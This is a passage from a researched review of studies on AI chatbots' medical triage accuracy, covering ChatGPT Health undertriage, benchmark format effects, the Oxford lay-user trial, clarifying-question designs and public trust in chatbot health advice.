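In one scenario, a 27-year-old man who had been thinking about an overdose asked for help. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only how he felt, but in none of the 16 when he also reported normal blood tests, even though normal results would not make him any safer. Both versions received the same written advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

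The researchers then tested five more scenarios to see whether this was an isolated fault. Of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts in the full analysis, only four ever triggered the banner, and the other ten produced 160 answers without it. The banner was less likely to appear when the person had thought of a specific method, although this usually means greater danger. Only one of the six vignettes that mentioned a method triggered it.

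This may be the study's most worrying result, because showing a phone number is much easier than assessing an asthma attack. The researchers recorded only whether the banner appeared, so some answers without it may still have told the person to get help. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advises people with thoughts of self-harm to contact 988 or go to an emergency department, which they can do whether or not a chatbot suggests it.

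### The dispute over the test format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". The prompt did impose unusual limits, requiring ChatGPT Health to choose one of the four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

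The researchers chose a fixed format so that others could reproduce the scoring, and they acknowledge that a free-form answer might have been more hedged. They argue that people will use the product in emergencies whatever OpenAI intends. They also think real users are unlikely to get better results than the tidy, complete vignettes in the test did, because people leave things out. That is plausible, but real users can also answer follow-up questions, which the test did not allow ChatGPT Health to ask.

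In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. They first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. For an asthma case, they changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. The two Claude models got every answer right in both formats.

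Across these scenarios, accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style prompt to 70.1% with messages written the way a patient might write them. The first version of the paper, which contained only this experiment, concluded that the format caused the failures, rather than the models' ability. But the researchers had written new cases and changed several things at once.

For the current version, they used Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes, and the result partly reversed. They tested six models newer than the one in ChatGPT Health: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To limit the work, they used only the standard variant of each vignette, which contains no misleading remark or obstacle to care.

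With the original prompt, the six models' advice was acceptable in 81.8% of answers. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 cases, so it was about as accurate overall as the newer models. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and allowed free answers, accuracy fell slightly, to 78.7%, although the first version of the paper had suggested that this more natural format would improve it. When they kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter, accuracy rose to 84.4%.

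The format made a much larger difference on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many answers recommended less than emergency care. A range means that the two language models that judged the free answers disagreed.

| Undertriaged answers | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six newer models, original format | Six newer models, free text | Six newer models, patient's words and one letter |
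|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Overall rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Free-text answers look so much worse largely because their advice was conditional. When the message gave only the symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not check them. The judges had to pick one level for the main recommendation and disregard the conditions. The scale has no level for "today", so they often chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every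 free-text answer they marked as undertriage was rated C. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

Each format required a new answer, so some of the difference may come from changes in the models' advice and not only from the scoring. But a physician who reviewed a sample of the free answers considered most of them safe, including the two from these emergency vignettes that the judges had marked down. A rate that can change from 21% to 50% between formats is a poor measure of how many patients would be harmed.

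However, the replication does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest it because it was not available in Australia, where they work. In the asthma case with measurements, the newer models recommended the emergency department in all 12 answers, using the prompt with which ChatGPT Health had failed 13 times out of 16. The format alone therefore can't explain this failure. ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5-mini, a small model, which may be part of the reason.

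The 52% and the 17% are not directly comparable either, because ChatGPT Health was tested on all 16 variants of each case and the newer models only on the standard one. On the standard variants alone, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the four emergencies. Using only those variants may also make the newer models look safer than they are. In a separate check with all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 always chose the emergency department, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 variants of the asthma case and 9 of the ketoacidosis case. Claude Opus 4.6 did particularly badly when the patient passed on a misleading remark.

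The two teams also disagree about whether the man with asthma needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would have delayed his care, but the physician who checked the replication was not convinced. The emergency label is easier to defend in the version that includes his raised carbon dioxide. The symptoms-only version omits that measurement but keeps the label. That version was the only case on which the newer models did badly in every format.

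### Advice given too early

Fraile Navarro and colleagues defend conditional answers as a reasonable first step in a conversation. In their test, 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A telephone nurse works in much the same way but asks one question at a time, whereas a chatbot may list every possibility at once.

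In one example, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It advised sitting down and sipping water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, and then went through common causes such as dehydration and anxiety. It asked only at the end whether the room was spinning and whether the person could walk steadily. Nothing in the answer was unreasonable, but someone who is dizzy may not read to the end.

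The benchmark CARE-Bench tests whether a model gives the right kind of advice at each point as a patient reveals more. It contains 500 cases based on medical dialogues and patients' questions, each told in one to three stages. In one case, a patient first describes abdominal and back pain, then adds that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they almost faint when they stand up. After the second message, the patient should be seen the same day.

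Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages from 123 cases. At each stage, one of four responses is correct: asking for more information, self-care, nonurgent care or urgent care. Same-day care counts as urgent, which avoids the problem with "today" in the Mount Sinai scale. They tested the models first with only the patient's words, then with an added short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do.

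The models' most common failure was giving advice too early. When the right response was to ask for more information, they did so 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they instead told the patient to make an appointment, which can end the conversation before the patient mentions a symptom that would have changed the advice.

The table shows how often five of the models failed to recommend urgent care when it was needed, and how often they recommended professional care when they should have asked a question or suggested self-care.

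| Model | Missed urgent care, no instruction | Missed urgent care, with instruction | Unneeded care, no instruction | Unneeded care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 19.6% | 64.2% | 59.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 14.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 56.9% | 30.9% | 44.7% |

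Gemini Pro rarely recommended unneeded care but often missed urgent cases, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. The instruction made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 more cautious, so they missed fewer urgent cases but sent more people to a doctor unnecessarily. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model made for medicine, missed more urgent cases than any of the general models.

Only 51 of the stages called for urgent care, so GPT-5.5's 15.7% means eight missed cases and its 9.8% means five. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the cases and classified all the answers, including its own. Two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of its classifications, so most are probably right, but some near the boundaries may be wrong. The researchers limited answers to about 225 words, which may have cut off up to 14% of those given without the instruction. This would have most harmed the results of a model that gives its main recommendation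 at the end.

### Newer models, older models and caution

The most encouraging results come from *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, the team gave six models 50 vignettes about urgent problems of the urinary tract and male genitals, including testicular torsion. Half of the patients needed to go to an emergency department at once. The team used the models' ordinary web versions and asked about each vignette in Chinese three times, each time in a new conversation. The models could answer freely, and two urologists classified their recommendations.

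GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX and the assistant from Ant Group each recommended emergency care in all 75 answers where it was needed. Kimi 3.0 did so in 98.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 93.3%. Some of the vignettes included reassuring remarks from relatives or symptoms that the patient played down. These results suggest that good models can recognise emergencies in free text when the scale measures the right thing, although many urological emergencies have distinctive symptoms.

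The models were worse at telling people that they could stay at home. They recognised between 51.5% and 87.9% of the cases that needed only observation, depending on the model. The urologists also found dangerous errors in 28 of the 900 answers (3.1%), including instructions for unsafe self-treatment. An answer that correctly tells a patient to go to hospital can still cause harm if it also tells them to try something risky first.

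*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) did not find steady improvement from one model to the next. The study gave 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, the same 45 vignettes ten times each. The vignettes came from real people who had described their symptoms online. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care.

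The highest accuracy, 74%, came from o1-mini, a model from 2024. GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode made 217 mistakes in 450 answers, and all but one of them recommended more urgent care than necessary. Its accuracy was poor, but mistakes of this kind are much less serious for someone worried about a missed emergency.

The test provides little evidence about undertriage (advising less urgent care than a patient needs) because only two of the 45 vignettes were emergencies. Emergencies are similarly rare among people who ask about symptoms online. Every model except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies each time. GPT-5 missed an emergency in 2 of 20 answers without reasoning and 3 of 20 with reasoning.

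Kopka and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by an average of four percentage points if they asked ten times and took the least urgent answer. This works here because most errors overstate the urgency and almost none of the cases are emergencies. It would be a bad rule for a person to follow, because one mistaken "stay at home" would override nine correct warnings.

### How often current chatbots miss emergencies

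The 51.6% undertriage rate comes from testing one version of ChatGPT Health on two illnesses over three days in January 2026. It is not a current rate for ChatGPT or for chatbots in general. OpenAI relaunched the feature in July with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users, according to OpenAI, and GPT-5.6 Sol for paid users, according to CMOtech US. In June, OpenAI had published a physicians' review of GPT-5.5 Instant that covered missed warning signs but did not include an undertriage rate. The Mount Sinai team planned to test updated versions.

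Results from newer models vary too widely to support a single replacement figure. GPT-5.6 Sol missed none of the urological emergencies in August, while GPT-5.5 missed 10% to 16% of the urgent cases in CARE-Bench. In the respiratory study by Xiao and colleagues, 22% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to high-risk questions were unacceptable, although some failed for reasons other than urgency. The teams studied different illnesses and defined "urgent" differently.

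Undertriage has probably become uncommon for emergencies with well-known signs, at least when the person describes those signs clearly to a leading model. It remains a risk when the danger depends on how an illness is changing, as in the asthma case, or when the first message leaves out something important. Overtriage is still common, and some of the improvement in recognising emergencies may come from greater caution.

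Because the two errors have such different consequences, a chatbot's warning deserves more trust than its reassurance. Mount Sinai advises people with worsening or concerning symptoms, such as chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or confusion, to seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) quotes two doctors who encourage patients to use these tools for other purposes. One of them, Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, recommends using a chatbot shortly before or after seeing a doctor, but discourages using one to decide whether a situation is an emergency.

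## What happens when real people hold the conversation

Outside vignette tests, users decide what to mention, which questions to answer and how much of the reply to believe. When Oxford researchers tested this with ordinary people, those who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than those who didn't, and they were worse at working out what was wrong.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

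Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. The illnesses included a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The scenarios also described the person's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

Participants then said which health service they needed, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who had not seen the first group's answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition on the combined list.

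One group used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

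| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

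The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that the chatbot users had. At most about 48% of the control group named one, so people without a chatbot were not good at this either. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The four groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Overall, participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. In a short summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for working out what is wrong, but the chatbots made no clear difference to where people decided to seek care.

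The models' own advice on care was also often wrong. Someone who always followed GPT-4o's advice when it was given the whole scenario would have been right about 65% of the time, and someone who followed Llama 3's would have been right less than half the time.

### Where the right answer got lost

Much of the drop in accuracy happened before participants had to decide anything. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they read the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later, some because the model asked.

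*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes, found that users may unintentionally omit context and get misleading answers as a result. For example, someone with gallstones might write that her stomach hurts and not think to add that the pain comes on after fatty meals, which a doctor would ask about.

Some of the drop may have occurred because participants asked different questions from the researchers. The researchers asked the models directly for the relevant conditions, whereas a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor, and a chatbot could answer that sensibly without naming any condition.

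The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). One model gave a participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling Australia's emergency number. In the most dangerous inconsistency, two participants described the bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

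The rest of the loss came after the model had replied. Fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition, although the models had mentioned one about twice as often. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. This was only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

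A person with no medical training who sees two plausible conditions, one of them wrong, has little to go on except how the answer sounds. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. Another participant held back a symptom and later used it to check whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted. This was a clever test, but it gave the model less information. A few participants noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

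Thirty transcripts are enough to show how these failures happen, but not how often. The trial's main comparison is much more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and about the same number dropped out of each group.

It is less certain how well the result applies to people who are actually ill. The participants were paid £2.25 to read about pain they did not feel, so they had little reason to keep asking questions. A sick person has more reason to, and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened to think clearly. Most of the illnesses were common, which may have helped the control group because people already know something about colds and hay fever. A chatbot might help more when the illness is rare.

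### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

The Oxford team checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, about the same conditions as the scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. In 26 of the 30, it was also higher than the share who chose the right care.

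Exam questions supply all the facts, so it is no surprise that models scored higher on them. A bigger problem is that the scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. A developer therefore could not have used the exam to find out which illnesses its chatbot handled safely.

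Another common substitute is a simulated patient, a second language model that plays the user. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the two questions. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right care 57.3% of the time. Real people given the same scenario differed widely, but in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

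The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on the choice of care. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient still writes like a language model. It has the whole scenario in its context, so it can easily pass on the important symptoms, and it can interpret the reply. Telling it to act as if it had no medical knowledge doesn't make it forget to mention something or skim a long answer. A more elaborate simulation might behave more like real people, but researchers would have to compare the two to find out.

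Researchers continue to build tests with simulated patients because they are fast and nobody can get hurt. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a model explains to simulated patients how to look after themselves after leaving hospital. The paper proposes this as a screening step before tests with real patients, and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated it against real conversations. The test also leaves out patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, who may find such a conversation hardest. Screening is a reasonable use because a model that fails with an easy simulated patient needs more work, but the Oxford results suggest that passing proves little.

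### A symptom checker that did help

An earlier trial in Germany compared ChatGPT with Ada, a well-regarded symptom checker. In March 2024, 600 people each read one of 27 descriptions that patients had written of their own symptoms. They decided whether the case called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Then they saw advice from one of the two tools and decided again.

Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share was 54.8% before the advice and 54.2% after it.

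The researchers entered the symptoms into both tools themselves and showed participants the resulting advice, so participants could not do worse by forgetting to mention something. ChatGPT still did not help. Giving the model all the facts may therefore not be enough if its advice is too cautious or people can't use it.

Most of the difference between the tools came from minor problems. Participants correctly recognised 13.1% of the cases that needed only self-care before seeing Ada's advice and 36.9% afterwards. With ChatGPT, the figure fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Only 50 of the 299 people who saw ChatGPT's advice changed their decision, and 39 of them chose more urgent care. Among those who saw Ada's advice, more people lowered the urgency than raised it.

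The researchers also interviewed 24 other people while they used one of the two tools. Some were overwhelmed by a long list of possible diagnoses, or confused because the advice contradicted their first impression, so they decided to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure that the problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Participants liked that Ada gave numbers with its suggestions, such as how many people out of 100 with these symptoms have a given condition, and one complained that ChatGPT did not.

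The German trial tested one of the best symptom checkers, so others may not help as much, and it used a version of ChatGPT from early 2024. People with a chatbot in the Oxford trial still tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, whereas using ChatGPT in the German trial led people to choose a higher level of care, perhaps because the German cases included many minor complaints. But neither trial found that a chatbot helped laypeople choose the right level of care.

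### The missing trial with current models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are long out of date. Current models have more medical knowledge and seem better at prompting users for missing information, and both changes could help ordinary users. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them would do any better.

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford test with newer models. The result is good evidence about chatbots in 2024 and a reason to demand the same kind of test of current models, but we can't infer from it how well people do with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

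The trial most like Oxford's is a much larger one in China, registered as NCT07250516. According to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then used either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or an ordinary search engine and answered again. The team also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced physicians and to four models working alone, so the trial should be able to measure the same losses as the Oxford trial.

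Huazhong University of Science and Technology lists the trial as completed on 1 July 2025, but the results do not seem to have been published. The rules exclude people who answered "don't know", and those who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three minutes with the search engine. These exclusions could affect the results, because hasty users may benefit least from a chatbot and the different time limits could make the two groups less comparable. The trial's DeepSeek models, v3 and r1, are now older models.

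Other research does little to fill the gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review published in September 2026, found that studies of symptom assessment relied mainly on people's own reports of their use and opinions. Someone may intend to follow a chatbot's advice without having understood it correctly.

### Chatbots that ask before they answer

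If people leave out important facts, one response is to teach them to give better descriptions. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public how to use commercial chatbots and considers what part the NHS should play. It is easy to teach people to give their age, their medicines and how long their symptoms have lasted, but no short course can teach them which of their symptoms will turn out to matter.

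The alternative is to have the chatbot ask questions, as a doctor does. The woman with the cholesterol result may not think to mention missed tablets, but she can easily answer a question about them.

People seem to like chatbots that ask questions before answering, when the designers do it well. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google interviewed people while they asked chatbots about their own health. In the first round, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. One of them said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

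In the second round, the chatbot asked for missing facts in nearly every answer, but the answers were long and the questions came in the middle or at the end. Only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and others did not think they needed to reply. One took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

Sayres and colleagues then built a version called Wayfinding AI, which shows its questions in the main column and its best answer so far in a separate column. They compared it with an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot in a randomised, blinded study. All 130 participants used both, in random order, to ask a health question of their own. Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary chatbot.

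Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation than the chatbot it was compared with, but had no clear preference for which to use in future. The study changed both the questions and the layout, so it can't show which made the difference. It also did not measure whether the answers were right, and a chatbot that asks many questions may seem thorough even if the replies add nothing useful.

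### Does asking make the answer more accurate?

A much larger Google study did measure accuracy. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, offered a research chatbot to Fitbit users in the US between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to five versions, all built on Gemini:

- an ordinary chat in which the user decided what to mention
- an interview with fixed questions about matters such as where the symptom was, when it began and what made it worse
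- an interview on the same topics in which the model could choose the wording and skip irrelevant questions
- an interview in which the model chose its own questions and updated its list of possible diagnoses after each reply
- the same kind of interview, but with the list only at the end

The researchers counted an answer as accurate if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the person reported getting from a health professional. All four interviews were significantly more accurate than the ordinary chat, by about 28% on average. The two based on standard medical questions reached 77.5% and the two in which the model chose its own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the chatbot ask questions seems to matter more than which questions it asks.

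Three family doctors also took part in a comparison based on 517 of the conversations. For each conversation, two doctors read the transcript and wrote their own lists of five diagnoses, and the third judged all the lists without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's lists contained the reported diagnosis more often than the doctors' did, but the doctors had to rely on the chatbot's interview and could not ask their own questions.

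This is the best evidence so far that asking questions helps, because the users had real symptoms and the researchers assigned the versions at random. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have remembered it wrongly or received a wrong one. About 40,000 people had enrolled, and most never completed a conversation. If long interviews drove away people with vague or complicated symptoms, the interview versions would look more accurate than they are.

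The study also had no group without AI, and it scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. A list of five suggestions is more likely to include the right one, but the Oxford participants struggled to choose from about two. Having the chatbot ask questions could therefore recover much of the information users leave out, but still not help them choose among its suggestions.

*MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that asks the question whose answer should best narrow down the possible diagnoses. For example, if two illnesses cause a cough but only one causes a fever, asking about fever helps tell them apart. In tests on published medical cases with one type of information hidden, such as symptoms or laboratory results, the system was more accurate than a model that answered immediately. The gains were especially large when laboratory tests or scans were missing. However, the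 tests involved no human users, and a person at home usually can't supply a scan when asked.

### A fixed questionnaire or a conversation

Symptom checkers have always asked questions before giving an answer, which may be one reason Ada helped people in the German trial. Some companies now put a language model in front of a symptom checker, so people can describe the problem in their own words while the older software still selects the next question.

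Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared the two interfaces on Symptomate, a free website, using 116,890 completed sessions from January to August 2025. They work for Infermedica, which makes the tool, and so have an interest in its success. Both interfaces used the same medical software, which estimates the probability of each illness and updates it after every answer.

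| | Questionnaire | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 100,533 | 16,357 |
| Share of started sessions that users finished | 73% | 54% |
| Typical length | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Symptoms and risk factors collected (median) | 32 | 36 |
| Users who reported a recent stressful situation | 1.0% | 13.3% |

The chatbot collected slightly more information than the questionnaire but took almost twice as long, and nearly half of its users gave up before the end. Stress came up more often largely because the chatbot asked an open question about recent changes in the person's life, which the company could add to the questionnaire. Some of the extra information may also be wrong, since only 73% of the medical terms that the language model extracted from users' messages were correct in an early internal check.

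People chose whether to use the chatbot or the questionnaire, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. Chatbot users more often said they intended to follow the advice, but only 31% of them and 6% of questionnaire users answered that question. Marecka and colleagues did not measure whether either group ended up with a more accurate idea of what was wrong or where to go for care.

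A small trial in Pakistan should test the proposed remedy more directly. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, it began recruiting 220 people in July 2026. One group uses a version of GPT-4o that must ask targeted questions before it suggests anything, to fill in missing facts. To make its replies less confusing, every final answer must list the possible conditions, roughly how likely each is, and where to seek care and why. The control group uses ordinary GPT-4o, and both groups can also search the web.

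The new version combines the questions with the fixed format, so the trial won't show which of them helps. With 220 people, it could also miss a modest improvement. GPT-4o is an old model, but it was one of the three in the Oxford trial, so a clear success would suggest that better design could have prevented some of the failures there. The researchers expect to finish in July 2027.

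## Trust, benefit and harm when people act on the advice

A chatbot's advice affects people's health only if they follow it, so its benefit or harm depends partly on whether they believe the right answers more than the wrong ones.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 15 short chatbot exchanges about five common health problems to 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. Between 62% and 87% of participants recognised each accurate answer as accurate. The table shows how participants judged the inaccurate answers.

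| Wrong advice about | Thought it accurate | Neutral | Thought it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Child with a high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |

Participants did best on heartburn, which many people have had, and worst on the headache and the chest pain, where a mistake could be far more dangerous. But each problem had only one wrong answer, so some of the differences may come from how obvious each mistake was. People also rejected good advice, with almost 30% thinking that one of the accurate answers about the feverish child was wrong.

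These percentages are rough because an AI tool wrote the exchanges, the researchers decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician, and all participants saw the exchanges in the same order. The study found no significant link between trust and age, earlier use of chatbots or confidence in understanding health information. That analysis covered trust in general, so it doesn't show whether well-informed people were better at spotting the mistakes.

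In an older study with more worrying results, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers for accuracy. About 100 people then tried to tell the doctors' answers from the model's and were right about half the time, no better than chance. Another group, who did not know who had written each answer, tended to say they would follow the model's low-accuracy answers and rated them about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

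The result is less alarming than it sounds, because an answer counted as "low accuracy" if most of the physicians replied "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. Some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were also hurried forum replies, some with typing mistakes, so a model's neatly written paragraph could easily look better by comparison.

People seem to judge advice largely by whether it fits what they already believe. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. One scenario described a person with chest discomfort, with details that made a heart attack unlikely. Some participants read the intuitive advice to go to an emergency room, while others read the surprising but accurate advice to treat acid reflux. Participants rated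 the human nurse's advice as more credible than either AI's. They also rated intuitive advice as more credible than surprising advice. This difference was at least as large as the one between the human nurse and the AIs, and it was larger for chest pain than for a question about diet.

If this person doubted the reflux advice, the worst result would be an unnecessary trip. The same habit of doubt could be dangerous if a chatbot correctly tells someone whose symptoms feel minor to go to hospital.

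### How often people check

In KFF's winter poll of US adults, about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. In KFF's June 2026 poll, most people who used AI for health were confident that they could tell true information from false, and KFF suggests that this may be why few of them check it. Two years earlier, half of the people who used AI told KFF that they were not confident they could do this. Chatbots have improved since then, but the studies above give little reason to think that their users have become much better at spotting errors.

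People who worry about the accuracy of AI health advice don't always check it. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 62% of 115 respondents were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of AI's medical information, yet 78% had not discussed it with a health professional.

It is often reasonable not to see a doctor after asking a chatbot for health advice. Someone who asks about sore muscles after a run and decides to rest doesn't need to see one. But West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that more than half of recent users research health questions with AI before or after an appointment.

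Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, studied what happens when people take AI's suggestions to a doctor. They interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms, then surveyed 546 others in January 2026. Interviewees said they used AI to judge how serious a problem was, look after themselves in the meantime and prepare questions for the doctor. Some also used it after the visit to understand what the doctor had told them.

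Survey respondents rated statements from 1 to 5, and their answers fitted this account. Those who rated the AI's explanations one point higher scored 0.57 points higher on "calibrated illness appraisal", or judging symptoms in proportion and staying calm about them. Each extra point on appraisal went with 0.35 points more participation in the consultation. Multiplying the two figures gives an indirect association of 0.20 between explanation ratings and participation. People who felt that AI had helped them confirm or understand a diagnosis also trusted their doctors slightly more, which is some evidence against the fear that chatbots turn patients against doctors.

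However, "calibrated" is too strong a word for what the survey measured. Respondents reported that their own judgements were sensible, and nobody checked whether they were. A person who wrongly concluded that a lump was harmless, and felt calm about it, could score highly. The survey also included only people who had seen a health professional in the past six months, so it missed anyone who had used AI and not seen one in that time. Because it asked all its questions at once, it can't show cause and effect. For example, cheerful, trusting people may simply rate both chatbots and doctors highly.

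### Warnings

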